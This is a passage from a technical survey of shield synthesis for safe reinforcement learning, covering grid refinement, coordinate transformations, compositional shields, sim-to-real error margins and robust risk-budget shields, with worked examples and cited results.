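A sound abstraction gives the strongest guarantee. The JuliaReach shield for the ball keeps every run of the model safe, whatever the agent does and however long it plays. This guarantee has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on samples.

If this takes too much computation, one could verify a single trained agent together with its shield. A verifier would compute a set containing every state the agent can reach from the initial states and check that the set contains no unsafe state. It would have to follow only one action per state, and only through the part of the grid that the agent visits. But its margins for error can grow over a long run, and the proof no longer holds if the agent changes.

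A certified probability for runs of limited length is weaker but possible without equations of motion. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set of safe states from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For a given set, they work backwards from the last step:

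p_N(x) = 1 inside the set and 0 outside,

p_j(x) = the largest expected value of p_(j+1) at the next state, over all actions, for x inside the set, and 0 outside.

The value p₀(x) is the best achievable probability of staying in the set for N steps. The expected values are unknown, so Hashimoto and colleagues estimate them from observed transitions. They assume a linear MDP, in which the probability of moving into any given region is a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, with unknown weights. Each expected value is then a weighted sum of the same functions, with weights that regression can estimate. The program subtracts a margin from each estimate, and the margin is larger where data are scarce. With the chosen confidence, the results are lower bounds on the expected values for all states and actions at once.

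Such a bound avoids the problem with cells because it applies to the system's actual state rather than to an average over the cell. The program evaluates the bound only on a lattice of states, but it uses a Lipschitz constant of the known functions to subtract a further margin for the distance to the nearest lattice point.

The guarantee needs independent data for each step of the backward calculation. It also applies only to a set chosen beforehand, so the program uses one batch of data to find a promising set and a fresh batch to certify it.

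With N = 1, the result works directly as a shield. It permits every action that keeps the system in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. Since this holds at every state in the set, a run of m decisions stays inside with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, whichever permitted actions the agent picks. Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, unlike in the 2021 theorem, but the bound still shrinks with every decision. A 99% guarantee over the ball's 1,200 decisions would require an ε of about 0.00084%. For larger N, Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an action may be safe only if suitable actions follow it. An agent that chooses freely among the permitted actions can therefore lose the N-step guarantee.

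A shield of this kind was tested on a weak car that has to gain momentum in a valley, with limits on its position and speed. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this test, because the margin contained a hand-tuned parameter and the car's motion is deterministic, which a weighted sum of finitely many fixed distributions can't reproduce for infinitely many states. With each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the limits without the shield, and all 30 did with it. By the formula for tests without failures, 30 safe runs can't rule out a 16% chance that a run is unsafe.

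## Grid resolution, refinement and changes of coordinates

Whether the safety game has any safe cells often depends as much on the grid as on the system. Even with exact arrows, a coarse grid can leave no safe cells for a system that can easily be kept safe. Smaller cells usually help, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so much of the research in this area is about using fewer cells.

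### How a coarse grid loses every cell

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* illustrates the problem with a system that only rotates. A point with coordinates x and y, both between −2 and 2, circles the origin clockwise, turning 1.2 radians (about 69°) between decisions. A round obstacle covers the origin. The controller has only one action, which is safe for any point that starts outside the obstacle because the point never gets closer to it.

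On a grid of 16 unit squares, the obstacle makes the four central squares unsafe. Each of the eight squares next to them contains a state that moves into a central square. For example, (1, 0) moves to (0.36, −0.93). The solver therefore removes all eight in the first round. Each corner square contains a state that moves into one of these removed squares, as (1, 1) does when it moves to (1.29, −0.57), so the solver removes the four corners in the second round, leaving no safe cells.

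No real point can travel from a corner square to the obstacle. A point that starts at (1, 1) always stays 1.41 from the origin. But the game tracks only the point's square, so the opponent can continue from any other state in that square, such as (1, −0.05), which is only 1.00 from the origin. This brings the point 0.41 closer, and the opponent can do something similar at every decision.

If leaving the grid counts as unsafe, no finite grid of rectangles can give a shield for this system with exact arrows, although the paper remarks that finer grids could. Rotation preserves area, so if no state leaves the safe cells in one step, the rotated safe cells must cover the same region. Repeated turns of 1.2 radians never return to the starting angle, so the only bounded shapes they leave unchanged are discs and rings around the origin, which a finite set of rectangles can't form. Sampling might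 still produce a shield on a fine grid, but only by missing some arrows.

The controller can win the game once it can cancel the opponent's shifts. In the paper's satellite example, the point turns by only 0.05 radians between decisions, and the controller can also increase or reduce the point's distance from the centre by 1%. These corrections cancel the shifts if the cells are small enough. The paper's grid has 176,400 cells, which would be about 0.01 wide if the grid is 420 × 420. At a distance of 1 from the centre, a correction is also 0.01, but closer in it is smaller than a cell. This may be why the shield marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead is harmless there.

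The control period also matters, because each decision lets the opponent shift the state within its cell again. Janssens, Banse and colleagues warn in *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* that short time steps add false paths and can make it impossible to find a controller, while long ones leave the controller too little flexibility.

### The cost of smaller cells

If the arrows and labels are exact and the new grid keeps all the old grid lines, dividing the cells of a grid never makes the safe area smaller. The parts of the old safe cells still form a set in which the controller can keep the game, and the finer grid may add more safe cells. The user could therefore keep refining the grid until the shield is permissive enough.

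The number of cells is the limiting factor because the number of simulations is proportional to it. Halving the cell width in k dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. Samari and colleagues note that the amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, because continuous controller inputs need their own grid.

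Most of the small cells in a fine grid are unnecessary, because precision matters only along the borders between areas that permit different actions. After the synthesis, merging cells that permit the same actions makes the table smaller but doesn't save any simulations, so a method that runs fewer simulations has to avoid creating the unnecessary cells.

### Splitting cells where the game is lost

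Brorholt and colleagues used equal cells in 2023 for simplicity and noted that their method doesn't depend on this choice. An adaptive version could start with a coarse grid and proceed as follows:

1. Simulate the sample points of every cell and store the exact end states as well as the cells they lie in.
2. Solve the game. Before removing a cell, check whether any of its sample points has an action that leads only to cells still in the game. If so, mark the cell for splitting. Also mark cells that contain both safe and unsafe sample points.
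3. Split each marked cell in half along every dimension.
4. Look up the stored end states in the new grid, and simulate additional points in the new cells.
5. Solve the new game from the beginning, and repeat.

The program has to run the check in step 2 during the elimination. On the grid of 16 squares, the finished game has no safe cells, so a check at the end would find nothing to split. In the first round, however, the check finds the square with x from 1 to 2 and y from 0 to 1. With a 3 × 3 lattice, two of its nine sample points move into a central square and the other seven move into squares that are still in the game, so the program splits this square into quarters. The outer quarter, with x above 1.5 and y above 0.5, leads only to a corner square and survives the round.

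The nine old samples can be reused after the split, but they fall unevenly across the quarters. Points on a dividing line belong to the upper part, so one quarter gets one point, two get two each and the last gets four. If each quarter needs its own 3 × 3 lattice, the program must run 27 new simulations per action instead of 36.

Splitting a square cell into quarters, each with as many sample points as the original, makes the points four times as dense. In k dimensions, each split multiplies the density by 2ᵏ, so three splits in two dimensions make the points 64 times as dense. The chance of missing a successor reached from only 1% of a cell stays the same, but 1% of a small cell is a much smaller region.

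However, cells that the program hasn't split can become less reliable. Suppose one of the original squares leads into an area that the program has split three times. Its rotated image has the same area as 64 of the small cells, so it overlaps at least 64, but nine simulations can record at most nine of them. Before the splits, one end point recorded an entire large square. Step 4 can thus lose true arrows just by looking up the old end states in a finer grid. To prevent this, the program should simulate more points in every cell that leads into a refined area. It could instead keep treating an end point as evidence that the system can reach all of the former large square, but then the split would bring little benefit.

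The program also needs a stopping rule. It can stop when the safe cells include all initial states and another round of splitting adds few new safe cells, or when it finds no more cells to mark. It also needs a minimum cell size, because some games, like the one for the rotating system, have no safe cells at any resolution.

### Grids with several layers

Control theorists have built adaptive methods of this kind, but not for sampled arrows. Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi (2016), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models*, study systems in which two runs under the same inputs converge. Their controller chooses both an action and how long to hold it. The error from rounding the starting state shrinks during a long action, so a coarse lattice of states is accurate enough for long actions and only short ones need a fine lattice.

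The synthesis program starts from the initial states and tries the longest actions first. It tries shorter actions, and hence finer lattices, only where the longer ones fail. For a voltage converter, this reduced the number of states from 936,000 to 6,000 and the computing time from 9.2 to 0.6 s. The share of initial states that the controller could keep safe fell only from 93% to 92%.

They also kept the temperature of three, four or five rooms between 19 and 21.5 degrees, with at most one heater on at a time. The last column below, calculated from their formula, gives the size of a uniform lattice with the finest spacing each controller used.

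| Rooms | States with several layers | Time | States in a uniform lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.2 s | about 240,000 |
| 4 | 45,000 | 6 s | about 420 million |
| 5 | 1,077,000 | 312 s | about 100 billion |

The layers make five rooms feasible, but each additional room still multiplies the number of states by more than 20. The method also doesn't work for the ball, whose runs don't converge. Its controller allows only the longest safe actions, so as a shield it would unnecessarily forbid the agent from taking safe short ones.

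*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids and doesn't require runs to converge. Each grid has cells twice as wide and time steps twice as long as the next finer one. The longer steps keep the system from seeming to stay in the same large cell. The program first computes all arrows of the coarsest grid and finds the cells from which the controller can avoid danger for one step. For the other cells, it computes arrows on the next finer grid and tests them again, discarding only the states that still fail on the finest grid. It then returns to the coarsest grid, treats the discarded states as unsafe, and repeats until nothing changes.

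The program does only one round of elimination on each grid before moving to the next, so it can keep a large cell that relies on small ones nearby. If it finished the elimination on the coarsest grid first, it would keep large cells only where they formed a safe set on their own. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018), this made synthesis twice as fast as with their previous algorithm on a system that circles around obstacles. For a voltage converter, using six grid layers, cells 16 or 32 times as wide as the finest ones covered most of the safe area. According to MPI-SWS's *mascot theory*, a page about the resulting tool, the layered approach was five times as fast as using the finest grid alone for a unicycle in a maze.

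*Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells* (Calbert, Egidio and Jungers, 2024) does not use a regular grid. Its program optimises the size and shape of each cell together with a local controller that steers the system from that cell to the next. It adds cells only along a promising route to the goal, found by a form of random tree search. This makes the method less sensitive to the number of dimensions. But it is meant to find one good route, whereas a shield has to cover all the states an agent might reasonably be in.

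### Why refinement overlooks missing arrows

Hsu and colleagues prove that their layers keep every state that the finest grid alone would keep, and that the resulting controller is safe at every decision. These proofs depend on their use of sound arrows. Calbert and colleagues likewise rely on known, smooth equations of motion, while Girard and colleagues rely on the convergence of runs.

With sound arrows, the solver's only possible mistake is to remove a cell unnecessarily, so it makes sense to refine only the removed cells. But missing arrows make the solver keep cells it should remove, and a program that examines only removed cells will miss them.

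In the earlier game with four speed bands, the missing arrow from C to D made the solver keep A, B and C. D is unsafe throughout, so the program has nothing to split and stops after the first round with the wrong border between safe and unsafe cells. The layered method would have the same problem, since a large cell that passes the coarsest test never reaches the finer grids. Large cells also have the fewest sample points per unit of area, so the method would use its least reliable samples to choose which areas to leave unrefined.

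Changing the grid until a program finds its first shield makes this worse, because the program may stop at a grid where the simulations happened to miss the decisive arrows. The simulations missed them for the voltage converter on the coarsest grid with two sample points per dimension.

A sampled version should therefore also add points to safe cells near the border, where missing arrows can change the shield. If these points reveal new arrows, cells that were safe in one round may become unsafe in the next, which can't happen with exact arrows, so step 5 solves the game from the beginning. To bound the missed mass, the program needs fresh random points after the last split, because it used the earlier ones to choose the cells.

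### Moving the grid lines

Another way to improve a grid is to move the lines between cells while keeping the number of cells fixed. In *S^3*, published in August 2026, Peper and colleagues measure a grid by how far a path through its cells can stray from any real run. Computing this measure takes 2 to 84 seconds in their examples, and it can't be used for gradient descent because it jumps whenever a cell gains or loses a successor.

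They therefore replace it with a smooth approximation. For each cell, the program tracks a box that contains all the states the system can reach from there over the next few steps, and at each step it enlarges the box by a margin to account for rounding to whole cells. It combines the size of the box with the distance between its centre and a simulated run, then takes a smooth maximum over all steps and cells. This takes about 0.01 s, and gradient descent can then adjust the interval widths in each dimension. The approximation's correlation with the true measure was between 0.68 and 0.88 for one step, but for two of the three systems it fell to about 0.5 for five steps.

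Peper and colleagues compared the result with two older methods. The first looks for a path through the cells that violates the specification, checks whether the real system can follow it, and splits the cells along the path if not. The second keeps all cells the same size and chooses their proportions so that they have few successors on average. The table shows how much each method could verify of the area from which the system really meets its specification.

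| System | Cells | Splitting along false paths | Best proportions | S^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Unicycle | 1 million | 45% | 81% | 79% |
| Mountain car | 4,900 | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 44% | 28% | 30% |

Moving the lines helped most for the mountain car on the smaller grid. Elsewhere the results were close to those from choosing good proportions, and for the unicycle, using eight times as many cells made far more difference than the placement of the lines. Splitting along false paths sometimes verified the most, but it was slow, taking 71 minutes for the unicycle with a million cells, compared with 18 for S^3. The three methods can also be combined, since one sets the number of intervals per dimension, another sets their widths and the third divides individual cells.

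S^3 isn't directly suitable for the ball's shield. It assumes known equations that are smooth and deterministic, while the ball bounces and its bounces are random. It also optimises the grid for one fixed controller, while a shield has to leave the choice of action to the agent.

### Changing the coordinates

If the system moves diagonally across all the cells, moving or splitting them doesn't help much, but a change of coordinates can align the grid with the motion. The rotating system is the ideal case. With each point described by its angle θ and its distance r from the origin, the rotation changes only θ. The opponent can still shift the point within its cell, but never to another interval of r. The round obstacle also becomes a straight band along the bottom of the grid. The solver removes only the cells that touch the obstacle, even though the grid is coarse.

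In general, a function f turns the original state s into a new state t = f(s), and the grid divides the new states. The simulator still works only with the original ones. To find the successors of t under action a, the program applies the rule

δ_T(t, a) = f(δ_S(f⁻¹(t), a)),

where δ_S gives the possible next states in the original coordinates and δ_T in the new ones. For each sample point, the program thus calculates the original state, simulates one control period from there, converts the result to the new coordinates and records its cell. This adds little computation and works with a black-box simulator. During operation, the shield converts the current state with f and looks up the cell.

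If the arrows are exact, the resulting shield is safe for the original system. The proof is the same as for an ordinary grid, since every possible step from s appears as a step from f(s). But if f gives several original states the same new coordinates, f⁻¹(t) is a set, and the program has to simulate every state in it. It should also label a cell as safe only if every original state that f maps into the cell is safe. The paper's formula only requires each point of the cell to correspond to some safe state, which may not be enough if the point also corresponds to an unsafe one.

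For the ball, the 2024 paper replaces the height with the mechanical energy per kilogram,

E = 9.81p + ½v²,

and keeps the velocity as the second coordinate. Energy stays constant in free flight. On the original grid, the opponent can take a little energy from the ball at every decision, so the losses add up over a long arc. On the new grid, the ball stays in the same energy interval until it bounces or the player hits it. A bounce preserves between 72% and 94% of the energy (the squares of 0.85 and 0.97), so the false losses are small in comparison even if the intervals are wide.

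The second coordinate has to be the velocity. Energy and height don't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and with them every cell ends up unsafe. This is probably because the opponent can treat a ball that has just bounced as a falling one and make it bounce again before it reaches the hammer. It can repeat this until the ball has no energy left.

With energy and velocity as coordinates, 650 cells were enough instead of 520,000, and the synthesis took 1.3 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with 19 minutes, which was the time for a grid of 3.6 million cells in the 2023 experiment. The 2023 synthesis for 900,000 cells took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so 520,000 cells would probably take a little over a minute. The new method would then be about 60 times as fast, rather than almost 900 times.

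In the new grid, some combinations of energy and velocity would put the ball below the ground. If a cell is partly below the ground, only some of its lattice points correspond to real states. These cells contain the states just before and after a bounce, where the motion is hardest to predict, so the program may have the fewest usable samples there.

For the satellite, angle and distance again replaced x and y. This reduced the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 and the time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The reduction is smaller than for the ball because the satellite also has to avoid several obstacles away from the centre. Each has a tail-shaped area behind it where flying straight ahead leads to a collision, and the grid has to be fine enough to reproduce these tails. The unsafe area around the central obstacle, which had been much too large on the original grid, now fitted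 closely.

### Finding coordinates without a conserved quantity

The cart-pole has no obvious quantity like energy or distance that stays constant and separates safe states from unsafe ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore derived the new coordinates from a rough sketch of the shield. On a grid of 20 × 20 cells for the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, the full elimination removed every cell. They stopped it after three rounds, when the remaining cells were those from which the controller could keep the pole up for at least three decisions. These cells formed a slanted, curved band. They calculated the middle of the band at each angle and fitted a polynomial to it:

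p(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.

At an angle of 0.2 radians, for example, the middle of the band is at about −2 radians per second, so the pole is swinging back towards upright. They then replaced ω with its distance from the curve, z = ω − p(θ), which straightens the band. In the new coordinates, 20 × 20 cells were enough for a shield that can keep the pole up forever, whereas the original coordinates needed 30 × 30.

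This saved only about a quarter of a second, so the example mainly shows that a failed synthesis can provide useful coordinates for the next attempt. It is unclear whether the trick works in higher dimensions, where one can no longer plot the band and fit a curve by eye. A sketch made after three rounds could also be misleading if dangers take longer to develop.

All these savings depend on what counts as an equally good shield. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar when plotted, and neither shield was more permissive everywhere in any of the cases. They also trained agents under both kinds of shield. With training in the original coordinates, the satellite's average return, which counts the destinations it reached, was 1.50 under the transformed shield, 0.79 under the original one and 1.12 without a shield. The original shield probably lowered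 the return so much because it closed off the area around the centre. For the ball, the difference was small, with 36.6 swings instead of 37.6. The paper doesn't report how many runs were unsafe under the transformed shields. That count would be useful because a single missing arrow affects a much larger set of states when the cells are large.

### Several small shields instead of one

In a system with several agents, each agent can have its own shield over the few variables it observes. In the line of cars described earlier, Brorholt and colleagues give each car a shield based on its own velocity, the velocity of the car in front and the distance between them. A single shield for ten cars would need ten velocities and nine distances. If a velocity has 16 possible values and a distance has 200, each car's shield covers about 51,000 states, while a joint shield for three cars would cover 164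 million.

The safety of a car in the middle depends on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, so Brorholt and colleagues order the agents from back to front. They build the last car's shield without any assumptions. They can then build the next car's shield on the assumption that the last car never hits it, and so on up the line. This order avoids circular reasoning, since proving each of two agents safe by assuming that the other is safe would not show that either is.

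They stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 s. For the original distance, one car's shield took 6.5 s, and they used copies of it for a line of ten cars because all the cars follow the same rules.

The same approach worked for a chemical plant with ten connected tanks. One of the tanks that supply the consumers can't always meet their demand on its own, because its outside supplier delivers too little. Its shield therefore assumes that the tanks feeding it never run empty, and their shields guarantee this. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

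The user still has to find suitable guarantees by hand. Separate shields can also be stricter than a joint shield, which can let agents take risks that are safe only if they coordinate. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, also divide a model into parts and compute the shields in parallel, for agents that can't observe the full state. The submodels exchange information about the states and actions where they connect.

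Brorholt and colleagues worked with finite models, in which the arrows are exact, and left continuous systems to future work. Sampled shields would make the assumptions that link one car's shield to the next less reliable. If the last car's shield permits a collision because of a missing arrow, the shield of the car in front relies on a guarantee that doesn't hold, even if its own arrows are complete. In a line of ten cars that all use copies of the same shield, one missing arrow would put the same mistake into nine of them.

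## What the shield guarantees when the simulator is wrong

Every guarantee so far is about the simulator. In the ball's simulator, a bounce preserves at least 85% of the speed, so a ball that lands at 12 m/s climbs back to at least 5.3 m, where the player can hit it. A real ball that has lost some air might keep only 70% of its speed. It would climb to 3.6 m, too low for the hammer ever to reach it again. More simulations can't reveal this danger, because the simulator never uses a bounce factor below 0.85. The sound shield from JuliaReach wouldn't account for it either, since it covers the same range of factors.

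Könighofer and colleagues describe this as a general limit of shielding in their 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building.

### How the errors enter the game

Numerical integration is the most familiar source of error. Brorholt and colleagues assume a numerically sound simulator when they state that Coshy records only true arrows. With steps of 0.01 s, Euler's method, the simplest integration scheme, would place the ball about 5 mm too high after each control period, which is a quarter of a cell on Coshy's grid. The error is always upwards, so the simulated ball would gain energy that a real one doesn't have.

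A simulator can also miss a jump. If it checks for contact only every 0.01 s, a ball moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm between checks and can pass through a thin board without the simulator detecting contact. The simulator then records a successor far from the true one in the grid.

Wrong parameters shift many end points in the same direction. If the true bounce factor is 0.02 below the simulated one, a ball that lands at 10 m/s leaves the ground 0.2 m/s slower than simulated, which is ten cells on Coshy's grid. Missing forces have a similar effect. The ball's equations omit air resistance, for example. For a ball with a terminal velocity of 20 m/s, drag at 10 m/s changes the velocity by about 0.25 m/s per control period, or twelve cells.

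A model can also leave out random disturbances. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the detailed robot simulator Gazebo. The controller's design allowed for differences between its simple model and Gazebo but treated Gazebo as deterministic. Gazebo's random noise caused collisions in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state.

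All these errors give the solver wrong successor cells. A misplaced end point adds a false arrow and can also remove a true one, so the resulting shield may both block harmless actions and permit dangerous ones. Some earlier conclusions therefore apply only to the simulator. For example, if sampling finds no shield on a grid, a shield for the plant may still exist on that grid.

Even if every arrow is correct, delays and measurement errors make the shield look up the wrong cell. If the player acts 20 milliseconds after the measurement, a ball falling at 10 m/s has by then dropped 20 cm and gained 0.2 m/s, so it is about ten cells away in both position and velocity from the cell that the shield looked up.

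### Adding a margin

The standard way to correct wrong successors requires a distance d such that the real next state is always within d of the simulated one. The program then records as a successor every cell that contains a point within d of a simulated end point, and solves the game as before. If a simulation ends near the edge of a cell, the neighbouring cell is therefore recorded too.

Suppose the measurement error is at most e, so the true state is always within a distance e of the measured one. The shield then looks up every cell within e of the measured state and allows only the actions permitted in all of them. It can skip cells outside the safe area, because the true state never enters them as long as the other assumptions hold.

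This rule can leave the agent with no permitted action. If one of two neighbouring safe cells permits only accelerating and the other only braking, an agent that can't tell them apart has no safe choice. Li, Liu and Ozay (2015), in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, avoid this by including the measurement error in the game. Their cells describe where the system appears to be. An arrow leads from C to C′ if some state in or near C can move to a state in or near C′. The margin around C′ must be at least as large as the measurement error, and the margin around C must also cover how far the system can move during the delay. A controller that wins this game works with delayed and inaccurate measurements. However, the margins add arrows, which give the opponent more moves, and Li and colleagues warn that this can easily leave no winning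 controller.

*Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) shows how to convert a measurement error e into a margin on the successors. If the distance between neighbouring states grows by at most a factor of L per step, a margin of (L + 1)e is enough, provided that everything labelled safe is also at least e from danger. The error in the current measurement grows to at most Le after one step, and the next measurement adds another e. For the ball in free flight, L is 1.1, so a measurement error of 0.005 requires a margin of about 0.01, or half a cell. For bounces at 1 m/s, L is about 20 and the margin is about five cells.

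A margin around the end points is least useful when a small error determines whether a jump occurs. If the real ball lands at 12 m/s and bounces just before the next decision while the simulated ball is still falling, their velocities differ by more than 22 m/s, and a margin that large would make the game unwinnable. A margin around the starting cell is more practical. The program then also simulates from points slightly outside the cell, so some runs bounce and others don't, and it records both outcomes. The proof by Li and colleagues covers differential equations without jumps, so it would have to be extended to cover the ball.

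### A cart on a hilltop

A cart on top of a rounded hill shows what a margin does to the safe cells. Its position x is its distance from the top in metres, with positive values to the right. Between decisions the slope increases this distance by half, and the controller can push the cart 0.2 m to the left, push it 0.2 m to the right or do nothing:

x → 1.5x + u, where u is −0.2, 0 or 0.2.

The cart falls off if it gets 0.5 m or more from the top. The cells are 0.1 m wide, and the real cart may end as much as 0.03 m from its simulated position. The table shows the best action for each cell to the right of the top, and the left side is a mirror image.

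| Cell | Best action | Simulated next position | With the margin of 0.03 | Safe without margin | Safe with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | nothing | 0 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.18 | yes | yes |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | push left | −0.05 to 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.13 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | push left | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.28 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | push left | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.43 | yes | no |
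| 0.4 to 0.5 | push left | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.58 | no | no |

Without a margin, the eight cells from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe. With the margin, the successors of the cell between 0.3 and 0.4 extend into the next cell, which is unsafe. The solver therefore removes the cell between 0.3 and 0.4 and its mirror image, leaving six safe cells. The agent also loses some actions in these six cells. Between 0.1 and 0.2, for example, it is no longer allowed to do nothing, because the cart could then drift beyond 0.3.

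The removed cells are dangerous. Suppose a steady wind pushes the cart 0.03 m to the right between decisions. The shield without a margin treats 0.39 as a safe position, but from there, even with a push to the left every time, the cart moves to 0.415, 0.4525 and then 0.509, where it falls off.

The margin rules out more positions because of the grid. With exact positions instead of cells, the controller could keep the cart safe from anywhere up to 0.34 m from the top, but the solver can only remove whole cells, so the limit is 0.3 m. If d is 0.06, the exact limit is 0.28 m, but on this grid the solver removes every cell. It works inwards from the edges until even the cells next to the top have no action that leads only to safe cells.

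The same example shows how a large measurement error can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a sensor with an error of up to 0.06 m reports a position of 0.05 m. The cart could be left of the top, where a push to the left is forbidden, or beyond 0.1 m, where that push is the only permitted action. With an error of up to 0.03 m, there is always at least one action that is permitted at every position the cart could be in.

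*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) proves that, for safety, the error an existing shield tolerates at each state is the distance between the set of possible next states and the edge of the safe area. This distance is zero for the cell from 0.3 to 0.4 in the shield without a margin. The smallest distance in the shield with a margin is 0.05 m, so that shield tolerates any error below 0.05 m, although the user asked for only 0.03 m.

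Shields that permit as much as possible tend to have little tolerance, because they allow actions that lead right up to the edge of the safe area. This calculation could show the user of a sampled shield where it is fragile, but the result would probably be too optimistic. Ait Si and colleagues measure the distance to the edge from a set that contains every possible successor. The sampling program computes only the end points of the sampled states, and other states in the cell may end closer to the edge.

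For the same reason, the margin d covers errors in the model but not successors that the sampling missed. In the earlier example, where all the sample points miss the bumper, a margin around the undeflected end points will not include the places where the bumper sends the ball. A margin may happen to cover a missed cell next to a recorded one, but to cover both kinds of error reliably, the user has to add d to the Lipschitz margin for states between the sample points.

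### Finding the distance d

An engineer can sometimes derive d from physics. If the ball never lands faster than 13 m/s and the bounce factor is known to within 0.02, the error in the rebound speed is at most 0.26 m/s. It is better to correct known errors in the simulator and use the margin only for what remains uncertain. For example, adding air resistance to the ball's equations takes little extra work. Treating air resistance as a possible error instead would let the opponent apply it in either direction at every decision, and the losses would add up over an arc, as they did with JuliaReach's false successors.

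The alternative is to measure the gap. For each measurement, the tester brings the plant into some state, applies an action, records the next state and compares it with the simulator's prediction. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with two kinds of robot and took the largest difference as their estimate. By the scenario approach, if the N measurements are independent, the probability of a larger difference next time is at most ε with confidence

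1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The first kind of robot was a small wheeled one in the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, and the second had four legs. Akella and colleagues modelled both as a unicycle, meaning a point that drives forwards or backwards and turns.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time between model steps | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Measurements used for the bound | 600 | 100 |
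| Share of differences within the bound, at 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Hardware runs afterwards, all successful | 40 | 10 |

For the wheeled robot, the largest difference was 0.198. The full set of 2,400 measurements confirmed that this value exceeded at least 99.5% of the differences.

This bound would be of little use in a safety game. It combines position in metres and direction in radians into a single number, so the opponent could apply all of it to the position and move the robot by almost 20 cm at every step. The robot itself can drive at most 0.7 cm in 0.033 s, so the controller would lose from every cell. Separate bounds for position and direction might be much tighter, and a longer control period would give the robot more time to respond.

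Akella and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their controllers against random disturbances up to the measured size, rather than the worst ones. Random disturbances largely cancel out over many steps, but a real error, such as a wheel that always pulls to the left, may not. The successful hardware runs are encouraging, but by the formula for tests without failures, 40 runs can't rule out a 12% chance of failure, and ten runs can't rule out a 41% chance.

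The bound also assumes that the measurements are independent draws from a fixed distribution of states and inputs. To approximate this, Akella and colleagues sent the robot to a random place before each measurement, and afterwards let it keep moving under the random input for a while. The bound applies to states and inputs drawn this way, but a shielded agent may spend most of its time elsewhere, such as near obstacles. As with the missed mass, the risk also adds up over time. Their tests lasted up to 200 steps, and even if the errors at different steps were independent, a bound that holds with 99.5% probability at each step would guarantee only a 37% chance of holding at all 200.

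The plant or its surroundings may also change after the measurements. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports different gaps for a walking robot in different environments. A bound measured on a dry floor therefore shouldn't be used on a wet one.

Conformal prediction gives a similar bound from a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. The next error then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest of 99 earlier ones. But a shield can violate this assumption by changing what the agent does. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses a learned model and becomes more cautious when the model's recent predictions were wrong. The filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware. According to the paper, however, it gives no formal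 guarantee, and exchangeability can fail if the filter takes evasive actions that don't occur in the calibration data.

A single value of d for all states may be unnecessarily large. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore fit a function of the state and action that gives a larger margin where the simple model is less accurate. They compare the model with the average of several simulator runs at many states, and use Lipschitz constants to extend the bound to the states in between. The bound applies to the average next state, so a shield that must withstand every outcome would need an extra margin for the variation around the average.

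*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) fits such a function with a neural network. In PyBullet, a physics simulator, a controller designed without the function left its permitted range, while one designed with it stayed inside. But both studies use a more detailed simulator in place of a real machine, so they don't measure the gap between that simulator and the machine.

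### Shields for a whole set of models

A shield can also limit risk across many possible models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates each transition probability from samples and calculates a confidence interval for it. The shield must keep the risk of a violation below a chosen limit for every model whose probabilities lie in these intervals.

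The shield gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. It assigns a new budget to each state that an action could lead to. This budget must be at least the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from that state under the worst model, so an unsafe state gets a budget of 1. The shield permits an action only if the average new budget, again under the worst model, does not exceed the current one.

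The budget prevents the agent from taking the same risk repeatedly. In the earlier example with a 10% limit, an agent could end up with a 34% chance of failing over four steps. With the budget, the first risky action uses up the entire 10%. If the agent survives, its budget is zero and it has to choose the safe action from then on.

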